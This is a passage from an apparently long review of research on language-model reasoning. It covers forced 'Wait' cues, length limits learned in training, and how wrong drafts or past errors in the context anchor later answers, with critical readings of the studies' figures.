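If the two centres are far apart, a model with little variety almost never gets near the reward. Widening its curve makes the exponential term larger, which raises the expected reward until the fraction in front starts to shrink faster than the exponential grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $\sigma_\pi^2=d^2-\sigma_r^2$. With centres 3 units apart and $\sigma_r=1$, the expected reward is 0.010 at a variance of 0.25, peaks at 0.081 at a variance of 8, and falls to 0.038 at a variance of 99. If the centres are closer together than $\sigma_r$, extra variety only lowers the expected reward.

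To check this on a real model, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as the answers vary more. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal traces to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%.

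The explanation fits the fall in accuracy better than the rise. A maths answer that is numerically close gets no credit, so random changes to answers would lower accuracy most on questions that the model usually gets right, and those were the large majority on GSM8K. A gain of five points therefore means that the model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Calling this gain an illusion seems too strong because the model is right more often, although it may have improved by making a second attempt rather than by finding the error in its first.

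The entropy figures also look too high to describe final answers alone. If a model is right 78.3% of the time, even an entropy of 3.0 bits would require wrong answers spread over more than a thousand different values per question. If the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, the number would be far larger. The measurement probably includes differences in how the model words its response, so it shows that the output became less stable but not that the final answers did.

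As an alternative, Ghosal and colleagues used the same number of tokens for independent traces and took a majority vote. A budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for about 40 normal traces on GSM8K. Voting raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, while forcing one trace to that length lowered it by 11.8 points. Ghosal and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 22 points between the two methods. The 10.1-point gain is a fairer measure of the benefit of voting, because nobody who had seen the curve would extend a trace of this kind to 16,000 tokens.

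All three models were small, and small models are especially prone to the loops that Muennighoff and colleagues saw after too many cues. Ghosal and colleagues leave models of 32 billion parameters and more to later work. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem of gains followed by falling accuracy and instability, also in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul studied budget forcing in other model families and in models without reasoning training, and report that it helps in some cases but not in others. The effect of forced continuation thus seems to depend heavily on the model, partly because of how developers train it.

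### A limit learned in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually limit the length of an attempt to save computation. An attempt that reaches the limit without an answer earns no reward, even if its reasoning was promising. *Budget Internalization* examines how this affects a model that is later allowed to write longer attempts.

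The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and tested it on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. The model trained at 4,000 tokens beat the original by 34.8 percentage points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. With the larger limit, it averaged only about 5,000 tokens per response, while the original averaged 27,300. Two other small models, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, showed the same reversal at shorter lengths. The researchers call this effect budget internalization because a limit that existed only during training has become part of how the model behaves.

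To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives AIME accuracy at different test limits. The first three rows show the original model and two versions trained at 8,000 tokens. The last two rows show versions trained to imitate the model's own correct solutions, all limited to about 4,000 tokens.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
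|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Unfinished attempts earn nothing | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Program forces an answer from unfinished attempts | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Imitates solutions that ended naturally | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Imitates solutions that a program cut off | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

The last two rows make the clearest comparison because both versions had the same amount of training on short, correct solutions. The version trained on naturally short solutions kept its ability to use a long trace, while the version trained on interrupted ones lost half of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The damage therefore comes from examples in which the reasoning stops because it reaches a limit, not from short examples in general.

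Forcing an answer during reinforcement learning avoided nearly all of the damage, but it also removed the benefit at short lengths. Nothing the researchers tried both avoided the damage and kept the benefit. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model gave a compromise, with scores of 32.4% at 8,000 tokens and 70.1% at 64,000. Training on problems where the model rarely hit the limit also did less harm. After training on GSM8K, the model scored 72.0% at the longest setting.

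The researchers extended the traces of the model trained at 4,000 tokens with up to four "Wait" cues, under a total limit of 64,000 tokens, which directly tests whether a cue can restore the missing reasoning. Accuracy at that limit was 2.7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points higher on LiveCodeBench than when the same model stopped on its own. Accuracy on AIME didn't change, and remained 30 points below the original model's.

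The paper concludes that training had compressed the model's reasoning and not merely taught it to stop early. The result fits that conclusion, but the test was fairly weak. Four cues added only about 2,600 tokens to the average AIME response, leaving the extended traces less than a third as long as the original model's. After each cue, the model wrote about 650 more tokens and tried to stop again. Removing the stopping point is evidently not enough to make a model reason at length, and the experiment can't show what 20,000 more tokens of useful work would have achieved.

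The losses were smaller outside mathematics. At 64,000 tokens, the version trained at 8,000 tokens was 2.2 points behind the original on GPQA and 1.0 behind on LiveCodeBench, and its responses were much shorter. The original model may have been writing more than it needed to on those tasks. The study covers only models of about four billion parameters, and it has one training run for each condition except in the main AIME comparison.

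### Where "Wait" comes from

A cue such as "wait" can only trigger behaviour that a model has learned to produce after that word. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it usually comes from text that the models imitate. In 18 cases they examined, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

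Imitating reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models that started without the word and were then trained on such traces, 13 came to use it regularly. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published every stage of training, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during the middle stage, when the training data began to include reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning could then increase a model's existing use of the word. It raised OLMo-3's frequency to 12.7, although another training recipe applied to the same base didn't raise it at all. A rise like the one in DeepSeek-R1's training is therefore weak evidence that a model has discovered how to reconsider its work, unless we also know how often the base model wrote the word.

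"Wait" may work as a cue for s1-32B because of the traces the model learned from. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the same family, almost never used the word. s1-32B learned from 1,000 traces by a Gemini model, so its response to a forced "Wait" probably follows what Gemini tended to write after that word. A model trained on other traces might respond differently, which would help explain why results vary so much between families.

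Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word "Wait" is necessary for good reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions to teach it to open sentences with "Wait", after which it used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. During subsequent reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% and the word disappeared, with no uses in three million tokens. It also vanished almost entirely in a second run with a much higher length limit. This makes it less likely that training removed "Wait" just by favouring shorter responses, which was a possible explanation because the initial traces were long and often hit the limit in the first run.

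### Does the cue itself cause a revision?

If "Wait" triggers correction, it should have a different effect from a neutral word in the same place. Kou and colleagues took traces in which the latest step was correct and the model would have carried on, inserted either "Wait" or "Next", and let the model continue. They used correct steps so that any revision would have to come from the word, not from an error. A language model judge that couldn't see the inserted word decided whether the next three sentences revised the step.

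For the final version of OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, the judge found a revision in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the base model. "Hold on" had as much effect as "Wait" in both models. A simple program that looked for a changed number found no such difference between "Wait" and "Next". These results suggest that "Wait" may make a model sound as if it were revising without changing what it has calculated.

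That would be an important finding, but neither measurement is accurate enough to support it. When another language model checked 50 of the passages in which the program had reported a changed number, it agreed in only five. The same check confirmed 19 changes among the revisions found by the judge, and the program had missed all of them. The judge recognised only 27% of the revisions in 40 passages labelled by human experts. Kou and colleagues therefore treat the test as inconclusive, and it remains unclear whether the cue changes the calculation, the tone, or both. Researchers in this field commonly count revisions with an automated judge, and this failure is a reason to distrust such counts until people have checked a sample.

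Another approach is to prevent a model from writing "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* with a method called NoWait, which sets the logits of these words to minus infinity. The method shortened traces on ten benchmarks with text, images and video. On AIME 2025, traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B shrank by 31%, from about 15,200 tokens to 10,500, while its accuracy changed by about one percentage point.

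So a model can do without these words on problems it could already solve, and many of the passages they introduce add little to the result. But NoWait doesn't prevent checking, because a model that can't write "Wait" can still write "Let me verify this" or repeat a calculation without announcing it. The word may also still help in the smaller number of traces that contain a mistake worth finding. A benchmark average is a poor way to detect that effect because most of the answers were right to begin with.

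## Experiments that put errors into the context

Researchers can test for anchoring more directly by inserting a mistake into a model's context and comparing its output with what it produces for the same question without the mistake.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, which predates budget forcing, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When the models judged their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. The paper uses the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others it would otherwise have avoided. The percentages suggest that the models could often recognise their mistakes, but they don't measure anchoring, the effect of the early mistake on what the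 model writes next. Rejecting a claim already on the page may be easier than avoiding it while writing, and a model that rejected claims too readily would also score well.

### Continuing from a failed start

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, tested whether a model can recover from a bad start. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, attempt each AIME 2024 problem several times and kept the attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They cut these off after 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens, had the model continue from each cut 16 times, and averaged the accuracy. Accuracy fell as the failed prefix got longer. They call this Tunnel Vision and argue that a model's first tokens commit it irreversibly to one line of thought.

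Selection alone could produce this fall in accuracy, because failed attempts include disproportionately many poor starts. Differences in difficulty are a less likely cause, because the zero-token condition uses the same problems. The curve shows that the model can't fully recover from its poor starts, since accuracy would otherwise stay level, but it doesn't show why. A prefix may not even contain a mistake, because after 100 tokens a model may have done little more than restate the problem.

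Wen and colleagues also compared a single trace with majority voting at the same total token budget. The single trace soon stopped improving as its limit rose, while voting among four or eight shorter attempts reached higher scores. The highest score came from 64 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They conclude that the strategy limits the single trace more than the model's ability does. But the budget was only an upper limit, so raising it has little effect once most traces end on their own. The single trace's score would therefore level off even in a model that didn't tend to keep its mistakes.

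Their remedy, the ParaThinker model, writes several reasoning traces at once, then reads all of them and writes one answer. Each trace starts with a different learned token to encourage variety, and the model can't read one trace while it writes another. A learned label on each trace lets the model tell them apart when it writes the answer. With eight traces, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 12.3 percentage points higher than with one trace for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. The gains over majority voting were 4.3 and 2.0 points, respectively.

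The extra traces added only about 7% to the response time because a processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve every trace. The design keeps an error in one trace away from the others until the merging stage. The model then has all the errors in its context at once. The gain over voting suggests that it can usually handle them, although it also has the successful attempts for comparison.

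### A wrong draft that the model is free to ignore

A model that continues a failed prefix has to build on whatever the prefix contains. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed that constraint by putting a finished wrong solution in the prompt and letting the model start its own reasoning from scratch, with a full token allowance. If the wrong solution had no effect, the model's accuracy would equal its ordinary pass rate on the problem. Selecting wrong solutions can't itself lower that rate, since one attempt's failure doesn't affect another attempt at the same problem. Any drop must therefore come from what the prompt contains, which makes it much stronger evidence of anchoring than a drop after a failed prefix.

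Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition problems from AIME and HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The other four were GPQA Diamond, the Game of 24 (a number puzzle), a corrected version of MMLU, and a test of reasoning about short programs. The three best open-weight models on each task wrote the drafts, so a model often saw another model's work. The researchers removed the reasoning traces, leaving only the written solutions. They kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and 653 number puzzles.

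The prompt told the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution. Each model made 16 attempts per problem. The table gives the pass rates for six of the models. GPT-OSS is a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, and the Nemotron models come from Nvidia.

| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24: no draft | One wrong draft |
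|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 78.3% | 41.6% |

The open-weight models lost accuracy on nearly every task, with a few exceptions on HMMT 2024. Ten AIME problems is a small sample, but the losses were just as large on hundreds of number puzzles. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on AIME 2024, fell about 6 points on both AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and rose 1 point on HMMT 2024. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy also held up well, although its three AIME 2025 scores are identical to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be a copying error.

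Sampling more answers doesn't fix the problem if every attempt has the same wrong draft in its context. GPT-OSS-20B solved an AIME 2024 problem at least once in five attempts 83% of the time without a draft, but only 40% of the time with one wrong draft.

However, the conditions differ in more than the draft, because only the prompts with drafts tell the model to check something. Cheng and colleagues also ran a version without that instruction, and the difference is large for GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows that model's results under all the conditions discussed below.

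| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 51.9% | 51.9% | 40.2% | 58.6% |
| Wrong draft, told to check it | 17.5% | 18.8% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| Wrong draft, not told to check it | 41.3% | 46.6% | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Wrong draft, told that it is wrong | 17.5% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| Wrong draft, revised first | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
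| Wrong draft, filtered first | 53.1% | 47.6% | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Wrong draft, after fallback training | 40.6% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Correct draft, told to check it | 73.1% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Correct draft, after fallback training | 50.6% | 49.0% | 44.9% | 49.1% |

Dropping the instruction recovered between 57% and 84% of the loss on these four tests. The draft clearly does harm, but the well-known fall from 51.9% to 17.5% overstates its effect, since the model lost about 11 points without the instruction to check. The instruction doesn't explain the results in general. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B did about equally badly with and without it, and on GPQA Diamond they did worse without it. On the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing from dropping it.

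### Staying close to the draft

A model's accuracy might fall because a longer prompt distracts it, rather than because it repeats the draft's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to look for repetition. The player combines four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each once, into an expression that equals 24.

Every such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. For example, a wrong draft might be ((1 + 2) × 3) × 4, which equals 36. Changing the second operation to addition gives ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4, which equals 24, so the distance is 1.

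Cheng and colleagues measured how close a model's answers were to a wrong draft when it wrote them with the draft in view and when it wrote them without it. In every model shown, the answers were closer when the draft was in view. The answers written without the draft serve as a control, because some puzzles have so few plausible expressions that answers may resemble the draft anyway. The prompt had allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, but the gap remained when the researchers removed that permission. This is the most direct evidence of anchoring in these studies, because the experiment measured resemblance to the mistake as well as the loss of accuracy. Staying close to the draft isn't always harmful, since a nearly correct draft may need only one change.

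Anchoring can also make repeated revision counterproductive. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer without a draft, then used each answer as the draft for the next round. Averaged over 16 such sequences, accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of majority voting among independent answers rose steadily.

The scores in the table nearly predict this decline. On AIME 2024, the model turned 17.5% of wrong drafts into right answers and 26.9% of correct drafts into wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, repeated revision would take accuracy from 51.9% towards

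$$L=\frac{0.175}{0.175+0.269}\approx 39\%$$

The calculation is rough because other models wrote the drafts used to measure these two rates. It still shows that the model has trouble with correct drafts as well as wrong ones, since it failed to keep more than a quarter of the correct answers it received.

### Knowing that the draft is wrong

To test whether the models had failed to notice the errors, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell them repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that they must not copy it. For GPT-OSS-20B this made no difference on AIME 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B fell further, from 43.8% to 25.0%. The warning helped other models. Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5% to 76.9%, recovering more than half of its loss, and Qwen3-32B rose from 41.3% to 48.8%, but neither got back to its score without a draft.

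On the corrected MMLU, five of the six models that received the label scored higher than they had without a draft. Each question has four options, so a label that rules one out is useful information in itself. On GPQA Diamond, all six remained below their scores without a draft, some by only a point or two, even though the label should have helped there too.

Labels can fail because they mark an answer as wrong without showing where the error is. They also leave the whole argument in the model's context. In the pencil problem, a model told that 59 is wrong might recheck the subtraction and still start from 74.

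In a second analysis, Cheng and colleagues kept only the responses in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. The Nemotron models scored higher than they did without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B scored lower. Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8% without a draft, and Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.8%. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9% without a draft, and Qwen3-32B scored 49.0%, compared with 65.0%.

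Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours high scores. The filter removes responses that accept a wrong draft, which are nearly certain to be wrong. A model may also judge the draft by solving the problem first, in which case the filter selects attempts that were already going well. The Nemotron gains are therefore weak evidence that a rejected draft helps. The losses are more informative because they persist despite the filter. Even when GPT-OSS-20B rejected the draft, it did much worse than without one.

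### Cleaning the context and training a fallback

If the draft's text causes the harm, changing it before the model solves the problem should help. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of changing it. In the first, the model revised the draft, then solved the problem with the revised draft in its context. In the second, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, used that strategy to pick out the draft's useful steps, then solved the problem with only those steps in its context. Neither method included the instruction to check, so the third row of the table is the fair comparison for both.

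Both methods helped in most cases. Filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B from 41.3% to 53.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above its score without a draft, and Nemotron-32B from 67.6% to 92.0% on HMMT 2025. On GPQA Diamond, filtering brought Qwen3-32B from 22.7% back up to 58.4%, while revising the draft raised it only to 27.0%. Filtering may work better because the strategy comes from a context without the error. But filtering wasn't reliable. On the corrected MMLU, Qwen3-32B reached only 39.1% with a filtered draft, compared with 70.6% with no draft.

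Cleaning also takes two or three calls to the model instead of one. Part of the improvement may come from giving the model another attempt at the problem when it rewrites a wrong draft. Comparing cleaning with a vote among two or three fresh answers would show whether revising the draft works better than starting over.

Fallback training aims to change how a model responds to a bad draft. Cheng and colleagues made 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B. In half of them, the model checks a correct draft, approves it and reuses the answer. In the other half, it checks a wrong draft, rejects it and starts over with a solution it had originally written without seeing the draft.

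Accuracy with wrong drafts rose by 23 points on AIME 2024 but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised it by 2 to 5 points. On all four tests, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did without an instruction to check the draft. For this model, changing the prompt was more effective than training and took less compute.

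The training also removed most of the benefit of good drafts. With a correct draft in the context, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 73.1% to 50.6%, close to the original model's 51.9% with no draft. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between robustness to bad context and use of good context. A model that starts again whenever it flags a possible error avoids the mistakes in bad drafts but also discards the correct answers in good ones.

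### The same mistake as the user's or the model's own

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether a model treats a mistake differently when it appears to be its own. A chat model receives a conversation with markers that show who wrote each part. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message, where the model could respond to it, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The measure, called the Self-Correction Blind Spot, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

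$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

On altered GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own response. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 97%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of errors: slips on trivial questions such as 1 + 1, errors that GPT-4.1 wrote into GSM8K solutions, and errors that models actually made on harder mathematics problems.

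| Position of the error | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui chose the errors regardless of whether the tested model would have made them, so selection can't explain the gap. The models had enough knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it. Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

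Part of the blind spot may arise because the model stops after giving an answer, which is a simpler explanation than a bias toward its own answers. Once a reply contains a complete answer, the most likely next token may be the marker that ends the turn. In Tsui's illustration, the model's turn states that 1 + 1 is 3, and then the model stops. When the error is in the user's turn, the model still has a whole reply to write. If this explanation is right, "Wait" would help by preventing the stop. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

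Tsui also compared the internal activations of two small models when an error was in the model's own output and when it was in the user's message. The average difference gives a direction, and moving the activations along it makes those for the model's own error more like those for the user's. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, this raised the correction rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while moving them the same distance in a random direction had no effect. Appending "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the first direction, so it appears to work by a different mechanism.

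The models' training data may explain the gap. Most examples in the common instruction datasets contain no words that might mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large collections of reasoning traces contain dozens. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 of those traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

The result is much weaker for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own solutions and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. But the models had already failed these questions, so some of the corrections may just be lucky second attempts, which any new sample could produce. The large gains from "Wait" therefore apply to planted errors that are often easy to spot.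 This is consistent with Wu's finding that adding "Wait" to a reasoning model's finished AIME answers led to almost no corrections, since that model had already checked its work and the remaining errors were its own.

### Errors that build up over many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer chain of small steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user supplies a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. Even small models can do one such step almost perfectly.

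Long tasks can fail without any anchoring because small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of continuing without an error fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns must therefore have dropped.

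This drop could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make a later turn count as wrong. With length held fixed, accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, the fall can't be due to harder runs having more errors.

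Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues relate this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals resembles a set of examples showing that the output should be wrong.

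Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on did not show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models away from continuing a pattern and toward completing the task. Another possible reason is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts with a new trace. The researchers read the traces and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Telling models to verify their totals at each turn worked less well. This instruction helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the added text filled their context windows sooner. The instruction did little for the Qwen3 thinking models.

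They also read failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is suggestive at best, because all the runs had failed and an agent that is stuck for any reason will tend to repeat itself.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests the effect of a single error in a smaller experiment. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, kept a count of the records it had processed. Around step 100, the program running the task added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. The model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs. When the program stated the true count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The task asked the model to carry the count forward, so the model was partly following instructions when it relied on the last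 value. The reminder also gave the correct value, which is far more helpful than a label saying that a draft is wrong.

### Are reasoning models immune?

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models were not affected by errors in their history, and Tsui found small or negative blind spots in most reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models, but nearly all of the open-weight ones did markedly worse when a wrong draft was in their context. The choice of models can't account for this disagreement, because Qwen3-32B with thinking on was tested in all three studies. Its AIME 2024 score fell by 24 points in *Contextual Drag*, while the Qwen3 thinking models kept their accuracy in the running-total task.

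Part of the conflict comes from the studies' different comparisons. Tsui compares the same error in two positions and has no condition without an error, so a model that does equally badly in both positions has a blind spot of zero. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, scored 49.1% on the harder mathematics problems when the error was the user's and 48.9% when it was its own. The error's position made little difference, but the model could still have scored higher with no error in the context. *Contextual Drag* did compare against a condition with no draft, and the same model's score on the Game of 24 fell from 35.3% without a draft to 5.4% with one.

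Cheng and colleagues also put their drafts in the user's turn, where Tsui's models corrected errors best, and many of the drafts came from other models. Anchoring therefore can't depend entirely on a model treating the mistake as its own.

The tasks differ just as much. The running total needs only lookups and additions, and the earlier errors are numbers given without any reasoning. The dictionary and all the words remain in the context, so a model that reasons afresh has everything it needs. A wrong draft for a competition problem is a full solution that a strong model wrote to a problem chosen because strong models sometimes fail it. Its error may lie in an assumption that looks reasonable, and the model revising it may not have a better approach.

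On this account, resistance to an error depends on how easily the model can solve the problem without the draft. This fits the small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, and the two proprietary models solved most of them unaided. But it explains only part of the results. GPT-5 scored lowest on HMMT 2024 of the four competitions, at 76.6%, and a wrong draft didn't lower that score. Most of the open-weight models also lost 20 to 43 points on the number puzzles when shown one wrong draft, even though they solved more than three-quarters of these easier problems unaided.

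Budget forcing probably makes errors harder to escape than all of these designs do, because a model that continues after a forced "Wait" has its entire trace in view, including every argument that led it to the wrong answer. Thinking models in the running-total task began a new trace at every turn, and the drafts in *Contextual Drag* had their reasoning traces removed. Wen and colleagues' failed prefixes come closest to budget forcing, but their experiment is also the one in which selection is hardest to rule out.

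## What models do when they reconsider unprompted

In experiments with planted errors or forced "Wait" cues, researchers choose where to interrupt the model. They can also search a model's ordinary traces for places where it reconsidered without prompting. Such studies show how models normally behave, but they make causes harder to establish. Hard problems produce both more reconsideration and more wrong answers, so the two will occur together even if reconsidering does no harm.

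### How often models change course

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and sampled their answers throughout the training. They collected over a million traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding a car out of a jam. A program searched each trace for cues such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had really switched strategy, and doubtful cases counted as no switch. On MATH-500, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority view of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

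The models changed course in 6.3% of traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote most of the traces, was right 2.6% of the time when it changed course and 16.4% when it didn't. That comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved. The table separates the three tasks, and its last column compares attempts at the same problem and adjusts for temperature.

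| Task | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points, may be chance |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

In mathematics, the adjustment shrinks the gap from 18 points to 8, so more than half of it came from differences between problems and temperatures. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is going badly, so the remaining 8 points don't show that changing course does harm. Measuring its effect would require knowing how those attempts would have ended without the change, which these data can't show. Changes of course are also too rare in these data to explain much of the models' accuracy.

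d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined an "Aha!" moment more strictly. The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage of training and rarely have changed course on it, and must now do better when it changes course than it does overall. Only 1.8% of samples met this definition. They report that DeepSeek-R1 also did worse after a change of course, but those figures look unreliable. A table gives R1 an accuracy of 54% without a change, which is implausibly low for that model on MATH-500. The same table puts its rate of change at 5%, while the text gives at most 0.25%.

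To see whether changes help when a model is unsure, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. They averaged it over each response. In the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a change of course were still 7 points less accurate, although after adjustment this difference could easily be chance.

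Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. After each first answer, the program asked again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The second pass still added something, since the two counts would have been about equal if the second answer had been another draw from the same distribution. Some of the gain may come from readable formatting, which these totals don't separate from corrected reasoning. The gains were larger for the most uncertain responses.

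### Early repairs and late bursts

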